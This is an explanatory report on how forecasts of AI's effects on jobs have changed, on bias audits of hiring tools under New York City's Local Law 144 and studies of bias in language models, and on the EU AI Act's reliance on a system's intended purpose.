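Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, compared the 2013 ranking with later ones by breaking work into very small steps. A plumber who repairs a burst pipe also takes the customer's call, calms the customer, finds the leak and writes the invoice. A single score for "plumber" averages over all of these. Gao and Huang used several language models to split 1,961 work activities from O\*NET into 15,817 steps, and grouped the steps by how similar their wording was. After forming the groups, they looked up how each measure of exposure scored the work in each one. Exposure is how far a technology could take over or speed up a job's tasks.

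The kinds of work at the two ends of the scale changed places:

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Ratings by GPT-4, 2023 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.703 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Monitoring physical equipment | 0.654 | 0.214 | 0.035 |
| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.497 | 0.504 |
| Data analysis | 0.340 | 0.543 | 0.601 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column can be compared. The middle column comes from a widely used measure by Eloundou and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to estimate which tasks a language model could speed up.

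Gao and Huang also estimated how much of each occupation consists of work with language. Across 618 occupations, those with a larger share of language work tended to have a lower 2013 probability of computerisation, with a correlation of −0.40. But the 2013 probabilities are almost uncorrelated with the 2026 index (−0.08), so the ranking as a whole did not reverse. One likely reason is that some jobs score high on both. Frey and Osborne put paralegals at 94% and general office clerks at 96%, and office support is also among the groups most exposed to language models.

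Part of the reversal comes from what each measure counts as automation. Frey and Osborne included mobile robots. The later measures concern generative AI, and some of them rate physical tasks as unexposed by definition. Roofers can therefore drop from the top of one list to the bottom of another without any change in roofing robots' abilities. Gao and Huang accept this, but argue that the choice of what to count reflects what people in each period believed machines were about to do. To check whether changes in the job descriptions since 2013 could explain the result, they also used the 2014 version of O\*NET's links between jobs and activities, and the most and least exposed jobs still switched places.

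They summarise their explanation in a formula. Let $\omega_{k}$ be the share of a job that consists of work of type $k$, such as language or physical handling. Let $\Psi_k(t)$ be how well machines do that type of work at time $t$, and $\Gamma_k(t)$ how much risk society tolerates in letting them do it. The job's exposure is then

$$S(t) = \sum_k \omega_{k}\,\Psi_k(t)\,\Gamma_k(t)$$

An invented job might be 80% language and 20% physical handling. If the risk term is ignored by setting it to 1, machine scores of 0.2 on language and 0.6 on handling give the job an exposure of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. With scores of 0.7 on language and 0.1 on handling, the same job's exposure rises to 0.58. Gao and Huang call the formula an accounting identity, since they did not fit it to data. It still shows why forecasters can know a job's make-up in advance more reliably than which of its tasks machines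 will do best. The make-up changes slowly, but the ranking of machine capabilities can reverse within a decade.

*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many recent measures of exposure to AI and found that they converge on high-wage jobs as the most exposed. Frey and Osborne had expected computerisation to mainly affect low-wage and low-skill work, and advised workers to acquire creative and social skills. Gao and Huang observe that such advice steered people towards the work that is now the most exposed.

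### Earlier measures that pointed to office work

Two groups of economists had found something like the new order before ChatGPT. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) compared verb-noun pairs in patents with those in job descriptions. For example, a patent for software that diagnoses disease shares the pair "diagnose disease" with a description of a doctor's work. The more often a job's pairs appeared in patents for a technology, the more exposed to that technology he rated the job. Webb found that robots mostly threatened low-wage jobs and conventional software mostly threatened middle-wage jobs, while the jobs most exposed to AI were high-wage and non-routine.

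The method had some support from history. In a later version of the paper, Webb first applied it to software and industrial robots, whose effects economists could already observe. Employment and wages had fallen in the occupations he measured as highly exposed to them.

The other measure came from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who published versions of it between 2018 and 2021. In *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), they linked advances in particular applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and strategic games, to the abilities that jobs require. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, describe the procedure. The economists started from an existing list of AI applications and O\*NET's 52 work abilities, which range from written comprehension to finger dexterity. People recruited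 online judged how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up the judgments gives each ability $a$ a total, $R_a$. The exposure of an occupation is the average of these totals, weighted by how much the occupation relies on each ability:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\sum_a w_a R_a}{\sum_a w_a}$$

The weight $w_a$ combines the ability's importance in that occupation with the level of ability required. Translation software is closely related to written comprehension and unrelated to finger dexterity, so it raises a lawyer's score far more than a roofer's.

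Frey and Osborne's labels and nine ratings both relied on a judgment about which human abilities were beyond machines. Neither Webb nor Felten's group needed that judgment. Both used evidence of what AI developers were working on, which could identify any job as exposed to AI, however well paid. They also treated AI separately from robots, whereas Frey and Osborne had combined the two in a single probability.

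This was a better design, but it did not really predict language models. Webb's patents and Felten's applications were about the AI of the 2010s, including software for recognising images and playing games. Such software has no body, so a list of its abilities will nearly always point to desk jobs. Sartor and colleagues have since applied the same procedure to 16 capabilities of robots, with a language model in place of the human judges, and found that pile-driver operators were the most exposed and university teachers of foreign languages the least. The result therefore depends heavily on the initial list of capabilities, though that list is at least easy to inspect and replace.

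A forecast could also identify the jobs most exposed to AI without predicting who would become unemployed. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2023), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested the available exposure scores against US records of unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, states and months. The best single score explained 10.7%, and all the scores together explained 29.1%. The scores also agreed poorly with one another. The data predate capable language models, so they provide little evidence about those models' effects, but they show that any single ranking gave policymakers little information about unemployment at the time.

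### The reappraisal of 2023

A few months after the release of GPT-4, Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* and conceded that the possible scope of automation had grown. They wrote that machines could now handle many online social interactions and creative work that recombines existing ideas. Their new rule of thumb was that a machine can potentially do any task that a person can do remotely. They also recalled their earlier remark that a computer would need a database and a benchmark to make a joke, and noted that computers now had both.

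They then made new assumptions about the technology. They wrote that the upper bound of what current language models could do "may not be too far from current models", because developers had already used so much text that they could hardly increase it by further orders of magnitude. They were also unsure whether anyone would devote much more computing power to training, since GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million and the business models were unproven. They expected that further training on human feedback would not remove basic faults such as invented facts.

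Models did not stay near that bound. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three months since 2024. Frey and Osborne had also argued that generative AI was not really an automation technology, because a person had to write each prompt, then choose and edit the result. This is much less true now that agents carry out long software jobs on their own.

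Another argument was that language models compete with average talent rather than with the best people, because developers need huge amounts of text and most of it comes from ordinary writers. This is plausible for a system that only imitates text. But developers went on to train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, and a model trained this way can improve beyond the average of its training text. Frey and Osborne had observed that AI does best where the goal is clear, as in the game of Go, but they didn't expect this to apply to so much professional work.

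The forecasts applied only if no major breakthrough occurred, and one could argue that the newer training methods were such a breakthrough. That would keep the forecasts from being wrong, but the condition also made them less useful, because a reader in 2023 mainly needed to know how likely a breakthrough was.

Other parts of the reappraisal have held up better. Frey and Osborne expected meeting people in person to become more valuable as machines improved at everything online, and physical work in unpredictable places to stay difficult to automate. They also criticised forecasters who simply count the tasks in a job that a machine can do. A list of a lamplighter's tasks, for example, would not have shown that the job could be automated without building robots to climb ladders. Engineers put a switch on each electric lamp, which made the job easy enough for children, and later controlled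 whole streets from a substation.

### Exposure and employment

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, treat a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They stress that exposure is neither displacement nor actual use. Even the number of exposed workers depends on how much credit to give a task that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built yet, and no data can settle that choice. If a clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks that a chatbot can already speed up and another 40% on tasks that would need such software, the clerk's exposure is 0.8 with full credit, 0.6 with half credit and 0.4 with none. Mouchel and colleagues found that this choice decided whether their index counted more or fewer exposed workers than the standard measure from 2023.

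An exposed job can also change without disappearing. Frey and Osborne compared language models to satellite navigation, which let people with little knowledge of a city drive for Uber. Osborne and Frey's group found that when Uber arrived in a city, existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10% but the number of jobs did not fall. Gao and Huang, citing an earlier study, report that employment in the occupations the 2013 forecast rated most likely to be automated grew over the following decade, but more slowly than in the low-risk occupations.

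The US job market has weakened since 2022 for many workers exposed to AI, but economists disagree about the cause. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues used monthly unemployment benefit records from January 2015 to October 2025 and found that unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off. Computer and mathematical occupations, the group that includes Frey and Osborne's mathematicians, are the most exposed in this data, and construction occupations are the least exposed.

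The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022. Around the same time, technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree, and a tax change made software developers more expensive to employ. Frank and colleagues found a large additional effect of exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release, but it nearly disappeared when they allowed for interest rates affecting exposed occupations differently. Researchers who only compare the years before and after the release could therefore mistake the effects of higher interest rates for those of AI.

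Benefit records, though, mostly miss people who have never had a job, because they usually cannot claim. To cover them, Frank and colleagues examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and for the classes of 2021 and 2022 the difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York likewise found that job advertisements in exposed occupations had begun to decline before the release.

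The most prominent evidence on the other side comes from payroll records up to mid-2026. As Frank and colleagues summarise it, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is about 19% lower than it would otherwise be. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Excluding technology firms and adjusting for interest rates does not remove the gap, but adjusting for education shrinks it.

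These findings conflict less than they seem to. Because the decline began before ChatGPT's release, something else must have started it, but AI may still have added to it later. The payroll records also continue for eight months after the benefit records end, a period when AI agents improved quickly. On present evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young Americans in some exposed jobs, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from the other causes. But in Denmark, where most workers use chatbots if their workplace supports it, researchers have found no measurable effect on earnings.

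The evidence from freelance work is clearer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labour platforms fell by 20 to 50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Frey and Osborne had estimated the probability of automation at 3.8% for writers and 38% for translators. Freelancers often sell a single task, so a client can simply switch to a chatbot, whereas an employer who automates one task has to reorganise the rest of the employee's job.

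## Bias audits and documentation built for systems that score people

Employers also use AI to decide whom to hire, and many did so before ChatGPT. A typical hiring tool took in a CV and returned a score. Critics worried that a tool trained on an employer's past decisions would repeat the employer's prejudices. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers and lawmakers developed methods to check for this, most of which relied on the single-task assumption. In 2021 New York City made one of these methods compulsory.

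### Checks that need a fixed task

Suppose police software labels arrested people as high or low risk, and records later show who reoffended. Among those who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly labelled 20% of one ethnic group and 40% of another as high risk. Researchers call such comparisons group fairness metrics. Comparing error rates requires an output that is either right or wrong, and a record of the right answer for each person.

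A developer can also explain a score by changing one input at a time. If raising an applicant's experience from two years to five lifts the score from 55 to 70, and a different postcode lowers it by 20, the developer learns that the tool rewards experience and penalises some neighbourhoods. This works when the tool has a known list of inputs and produces a number to compare.

Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, are short documents that developers publish with a model. A card lists the model's intended uses, known limitations and test results, including results for different groups of people. To write a useful card, a developer needs a fair idea of what people will do with the model.

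In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that developers of task-specific AI did much of this work anyway, because to train a classifier they had to decide what counted as a correct answer and measure the errors. That did not make the tools safe, and Relins and Birks acknowledge the poor record of such software in criminal justice. But outsiders could find the faults because they knew what each tool was supposed to do.

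### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. A council member sponsored the bill in early 2020, the city enacted it in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023.

The law covers any computational process, derived from machine learning or similar techniques, that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent bias audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

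The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

The auditor then calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

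$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the most selected group always has a ratio of 1. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another. The rates are 0.40 and 0.60, and the first group's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

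Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer whose tool scores 0.67 to publish the figure and keep using the tool.

Some tools give every applicant a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. In DCWP's example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median for "culture fit", so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

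Calculating an impact ratio requires less of the technology than comparing error rates, because nobody has to know which applicants would have made good employees. It still requires a single identifiable tool, a defined pool of applicants, and a recorded result for each applicant. DCWP normally expects auditors to use records from the tool's actual use. It allows several employers to pool records if they use the same tool, but pooling makes sense only if the tool does the same job for all of them.

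### The same CVs in a chatbot

If a recruiter pastes the same 200 CVs into a general chatbot, whether the law and its formula still work depends on what she types.

If she asks the chatbot to rate each applicant from 1 to 10 and interviews everyone who scores above 7, the law probably applies. The statutory definition covers language models, a rating is simplified output, and she relies on it alone. An auditor could calculate the impact ratios from her records, but those ratios would reflect both the model and her instruction. If next month she asks the same model who would thrive in a young, fast-moving team, she can infer little about the new ratings from the old audit. Another employer's records wouldn't help either, unless its recruiters type much the same instruction.

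She might instead ask for a one-paragraph summary of each CV and use the summaries to choose whom to interview. DCWP's examples of simplified output are scores, tags, recommendations and rankings. A summary is none of these, so this use probably falls outside the law. Most of the terms in the formula also no longer refer to anything the software does.

| Term | Hiring tool that scores CVs | Chatbot that summarises CVs |
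|---|---|---|
| The tool | One product with one function | A model plus whatever the recruiter types |
| Applicants | Everyone whose CV the tool processed | Everyone whose CV she happened to paste in |
| Selected | Those the tool moved forward | Nobody, since she selects after reading |
| Median score | The middle score in the pool | None |
| Past records | Comparable results from many employers | Conversations that may all differ |

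A recruiter who does ask for ratings can also stay outside the law by treating them as a minor factor, which outsiders can't easily check. *Null Compliance* explains that two employers could use identical software but have a different legal status because of how each describes its own decisions. Ordinary scoring tools raised the same problem, so it isn't new to language models. Recruiters may also follow software more closely than they realise. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

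The council understandably overlooked chatbots in 2021. GPT-3 existed, but employers were buying scoring software from vendors, and people were complaining about that software. DCWP had more information when it wrote its rule. It published its second draft in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, held a hearing in January and adopted the final rule in April 2023. The final rule widened the definition of the techniques covered but still required them to produce a prediction or a classification. DCWP could not rewrite the council's phrase "simplified output", but it could have explained how the phrase applies to a chatbot's summary.

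### Compliance and enforcement

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students and the researchers who organised the search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

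These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is out of scope, or may be hiding a bad result. The public can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers who answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These clients had a financial reason to do so, because the law's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help a rejected applicant win a much larger discrimination case.

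The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP.

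DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect tougher enforcement, including on automated decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

Technological assumptions explain little of this poor record. The council let employers judge for themselves whether the law covered them and gave them a reason to keep quiet, and DCWP mostly waited for complaints. The law would probably have disappointed its supporters in much the same way without chatbots. Better enforcement will not fix the separate problem with summaries.

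### Relins and Birks on policing

British police forces face similar choices about general-purpose AI, which its promoters recommend for drafting reports, summarising intelligence and sorting incoming cases. Official guidance on police AI usually covers accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI makes all four harder to assess.

The accuracy of a risk score can be measured by its error rate, but there is no agreed standard for which omissions make a language model's summary wrong. If a model condenses a ten-page witness statement into one page, every sentence may be true, yet the page may omit that the witness was not wearing her glasses. Relins and Birks point to programming, where checking should be easiest because a computer can run the code. Even there, one researcher found that code that passed its automatic tests was often unfit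 for use.

The model might show bias by describing one man as "aggressive" and another, who behaved the same way, as "distressed". An error count would miss this, and a police force can't easily have staff read thousands of reports for tone. Relins and Birks also cite research on models that passed direct tests for prejudice but still associated race with weapons in indirect tests.

A language model can fluently explain any conclusion, but experiments have shown that its explanations often leave out what determined the answer. An officer who uses a model to summarize a statement can still change a detail in the statement and see whether the summary changes. But a statement has no fixed list of inputs, so the officer has to guess which details to change.

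An officer who receives a risk score can add what the software doesn't know, such as a change in the suspect's circumstances, before deciding. An officer who receives a finished analysis can find mistakes only by checking it against the documents, which is the work the software was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces cannot have both the full savings in time and meaningful human review, and call the promise of both "incoherent".

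They also doubt that forces can reserve careful checks for high-stakes uses, because seemingly routine tasks can affect serious decisions. For example, a supervisor may rely on a summary of an incident report to decide whether a child needs protection.

Relins and Birks are most convincing on omissions. They go too far on human review, because checking a text often takes less time than writing it. If a summary gives a page reference for each claim, an officer can look up the few that matter for an arrest. Page references will not reveal what the summary left out, but a force could have experienced officers summarize 200 old cases themselves and count the important facts that the model missed. Relins and Birks think better evaluation methods are achievable. They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until such methods exist, and to prefer task-specific tools where feasible.

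They also insist that any tool with a general-purpose model inside counts as general-purpose AI, even if it is packaged for a narrow use. Wang and colleagues' analysis of evaluation nevertheless suggests a way to test such a tool. Evaluators usually test a general-purpose model's broad abilities, such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that barely resemble real work. Even on a well-specified task, a model's results can change with the wording of the instruction or with further training. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that evaluating the model alone cannot reveal concrete harms, because the harms come from the model and its application together.

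A tester can evaluate a model and its instruction together by fixing both. If an employer uses one version of a general-purpose model, with one instruction and a yes-or-no answer, the system is very like a classifier and the older audit methods work again. The results hold only for that combination.

### Changing only the name

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this approach to measure racial bias in hiring, adapting a method that economists had long used on human employers. The researchers created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave each application separately to 14 language models, instructing each model to act as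 a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

That gave 24,024 pairs per model. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, said yes only to the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only to the Black-named applicant in 443. All other pairs received equal treatment. The gap in favour of white names was therefore

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

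In an earlier experiment, economists sent made-up applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant difference. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

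So researchers can measure bias in a general-purpose model very precisely, and their method is more sensitive than the city's formula. If a model selected 50% of white-named applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black-named ones, the impact ratio would be 0.96, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The reversal between generations is a problem for a law that relies on yearly audits. A company that replaces the model behind its software in March may reverse the direction of the bias an auditor measured in January. Gao and colleagues also used a single instruction and required a one-word answer, so their figures provide little evidence about bias when a recruiter chats with the model about each candidate.

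In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested summaries, the use that Local Law 144 probably doesn't cover. They built more than 1,000 artificial CVs and had four language models summarise each one under eight names, which suggested a man or a woman who was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each of the nearly one million summaries had three factual sentences and a final one on how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the final sentence sometimes changed. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, a summary included the "ability to direct staff", while a summary of the same CV under another name listed only "staff management".

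The researchers then had a language model rate each applicant from 1 to 10. When the model was given only the final sentence, the ratings for the eight names differed by two points or more in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it was given the CV itself. No group did consistently better than another, so an audit that compares group averages would have found nothing wrong, even though an applicant could lose an interview because of a name.

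However, with the whole summary in view, large differences occurred in only 5.9% of cases, about as often as with the CV. Most of the summaries whose wording shifted sharply with the name also shifted when the researchers ran the same name twice, so much of the instability was randomness that changing the name made worse. An employer could cheaply find many of the unstable summaries by running each CV twice, then have a person review the inconsistent ones.

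Nearly all of this work concerns decisions that an institution makes about someone. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of language models concentrate on settings such as hiring and child protection, and that laws also target specified uses, as in the EU's list of high-risk applications. A job seeker who asks a chatbot at home what salary to request may get worse advice because of her name, but no employer has selected or rejected her, so there is no decision to include in an impact ratio.

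### Discrimination law still covers the decision

Recruiters who switch to a chatbot are still subject to discrimination law. Local Law 144 only added a duty to audit and disclose, and *Null Compliance* notes that DCWP reminds employers that other employment laws still apply. Illinois has gone further, and since January 2026 its Human Rights Act has expressly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

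In a US Justice Department case in February 2026, an IT company agreed to pay $9,460 over AI-generated job advertisements that invited only holders of certain visas to apply and so excluded American workers. According to New Kerala's *US Fines IT Firm $9,460 for AI-Generated Job Ads*, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said the department would not tolerate such discrimination "no matter who -- or what -- drafts a job advertisement". Gao and colleagues note that in June a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large seller of AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The claimants have yet to prove their case.

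The visa case was easy to prove because anyone could read the advertisement. A rejected applicant rarely sees what a recruiter typed into a chatbot or how other applicants fared, which makes a right to equal treatment hard to enforce. Published audits could supply some of this evidence for scoring tools. For a chatbot that writes summaries, the most practical substitute is to calculate the impact ratio from the employer's decisions instead of the software's output.

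The formula suits this use because DCWP modelled its calculations on federal guidelines for employee selection in general. If an employer interviews 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.67 whether the recruiter used a scoring tool, a chatbot or her own judgment. The ratio can't be used to identify which of these caused the gap, and it would not detect the instability that Nghiem and colleagues found. But an employer can calculate it whatever the technology, as long as it keeps a record of who applied and who got an interview.

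## The EU AI Act and the idea of an intended purpose

New York City regulated one use of AI, but the Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021, would regulate nearly all civilian uses. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* called the framework "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". One of those choices was to judge an AI system by its use instead of its technology. A program that screens job applicants would face strict requirements, and a spam filter almost none. By the time the Act became law in 2024, legislators had added a chapter on models not built for any particular use.

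### How the proposal worked

The method comes from EU product-safety law. A manufacturer says what a product is for, checks that it is safe for that use, and attaches the CE mark seen on toys. For AI, the starting point is the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 text.

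Take a company that makes software to help judges research the law. Under the proposal, the process would have gone like this:

1. The company states the intended purpose: helping judges to research the law and apply it to a case.
2. It looks for that purpose in a list of high-risk uses, which covers eight areas, among them policing, border control and justice. Legal research for judges is on the list.
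3. It draws up a risk-management plan, checks its training data, writes the documentation, and designs the software so that a person can oversee and override it.
4. It tests the software before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit the purpose.
5. It declares that the software meets the requirements, enters it in an EU register and attaches the CE mark. For most uses on the list, the company makes this assessment itself.
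6. The court follows the company's instructions, watches for problems and reports serious incidents.

A system also counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed outside inspection. A company had almost no obligations if its system's purpose was not on the list, although a system that talked to people had to make clear that it was a machine.

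The stated purpose also limits the provider's duties. Tests "do not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve that purpose". The provider has to consider the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and its training data must suit the people and places the system is intended for. These rules rely on the single-task assumption, because they work only if every system that can do serious harm has a purpose that its provider can state before selling it.

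The Commission did plan for change. It gave itself the power to update the list of techniques that count as AI and to add new high-risk uses without a new law. But it could add uses only within the eight existing areas, and it had to consider each system's intended purpose when doing so. Those powers would have worked well if companies had kept inventing new single-purpose systems.

### A model with no stated purpose

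GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) cites it as a leading language model with no intended purpose. Suppose OpenAI had offered it in Europe under the 2021 rules as a model for working with text, and a court had begun using it to research case law.

OpenAI would have been the provider, since it developed the model and sold access under its own name. But it would have had none of the high-risk duties, because working with text is not on the high-risk list. The rules also gave developers a reason to be vague about their intended customers, since naming courts among them would have brought the full set of high-risk duties.

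If OpenAI had followed the rules voluntarily, it would have struggled to decide what to test. Testers of a legal research tool can count how often it invents a judgment or misses an important one. There is no such measure for "working with text", and a test showing that the model writes fluent sentences would arguably be enough. The clause on foreseeable misuse would not have helped, because the proposal defined misuse as use outside the intended purpose, and "working with text" is broad enough to include legal research.

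A provider's duties would probably not have passed to the court either. Article 28 of the proposal transferred them to anyone who changed the intended purpose of a system already on the market, but only if that system was already high-risk, and GPT-3 was not. Another clause covered anyone who put a high-risk system into service under their own name, and a lawyer could argue that the court was doing this. That argument might work for a court that built its own research tool on GPT-3, but hardly for a clerk typing questions into a web page. The same research for the same judge would therefore have been subject to all of the duties if it came from a specialised product, and probably to none if it came from GPT-3.

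By contrast, a software company that built a legal research product on GPT-3 and sold it to courts would have been the provider of a high-risk system, subject to every obligation on the list. It would have had to document where the training data came from and show that they were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Only OpenAI could know this, and the proposal did not oblige OpenAI to tell its customers.

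The Commission's officials knew that companies build on other people's models, since an annex requires providers to describe their use of "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". They treated such a model like a part bought from a supplier. A carmaker can test a brake for its one job, but a model with many possible uses would be hard to certify.

The definition of a user excluded any "personal non-professional activity", so people who use AI at home were outside the scheme. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a will has a provider but no deployer. The deployment assumption therefore failed, as did the single-task assumption.

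### Why the Commission kept the idea

Boine and Rolnick trace the Act's design to a White Paper of February 2020, in which the Commission proposed to judge risk by sector and intended use. The Commission kept this approach after GPT-3 appeared four months later. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions narrow later choices.

They also argue that officials had a particular kind of software in mind. In 2018 the Commission had described AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, with some autonomy, to achieve goals. Then two scandals dominated the debate. Journalists had reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook activity to infer voters' personalities and target them with political messages. Both products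 used fairly old statistical methods, and their makers didn't call them AI. By 2021 the Commission was defining AI as software, and many of its requirements concerned data quality.

This history is an interpretation, but it fits the text and explains why the 2021 design suits a loan-scoring system so well. The Commission had less excuse than the OECD did when it defined AI in 2019, because by April 2021 the GPT-3 results had been public for almost a year. In the Commission's favour, its list covered most of the systems people were then complaining about, and its definition of AI already included "content" among the outputs.

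### The repair, 2021 to 2025

An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments. Each can rewrite the Commission's text before they negotiate a common version.

Critics objected to the draft almost at once. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that several organisations warned in the public consultation of August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. One of them was his own, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

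Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a revised text on 29 November 2021, a year and a day before the release of ChatGPT. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), general-purpose systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling or using one would not in itself trigger any duty under the Act. Anyone who put such a system to a specific purpose covered by the Act would become its provider.

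That would have made the court responsible for its use of GPT-3, even though it was the party least able to carry out the duties, because it could not inspect the training data or retrain the model. Developers only had to "cooperate, as appropriate" with those who built on their work. The Slovenian text also grouped systems that do one job in many products with models that can do many jobs. Its examples of general-purpose functions include speech recognition, translation and question answering. A speech recogniser does only the first of these, whereas GPT-3 could do several of them and other jobs as well.

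The governments changed direction in 2022. According to Uuk, the French presidency proposed treating general-purpose models separately from other AI. By the end of the year, under the Czech presidency, the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations of their own. They settled this position around the time ChatGPT came out, so its release can't have prompted most of the work behind it.

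In June 2023 Parliament adopted tiered rules for foundation models, large models that other companies build on. Uuk attributes this partly to the political urgency ChatGPT created. Parliament also replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, the phrase the OECD adopted that November.

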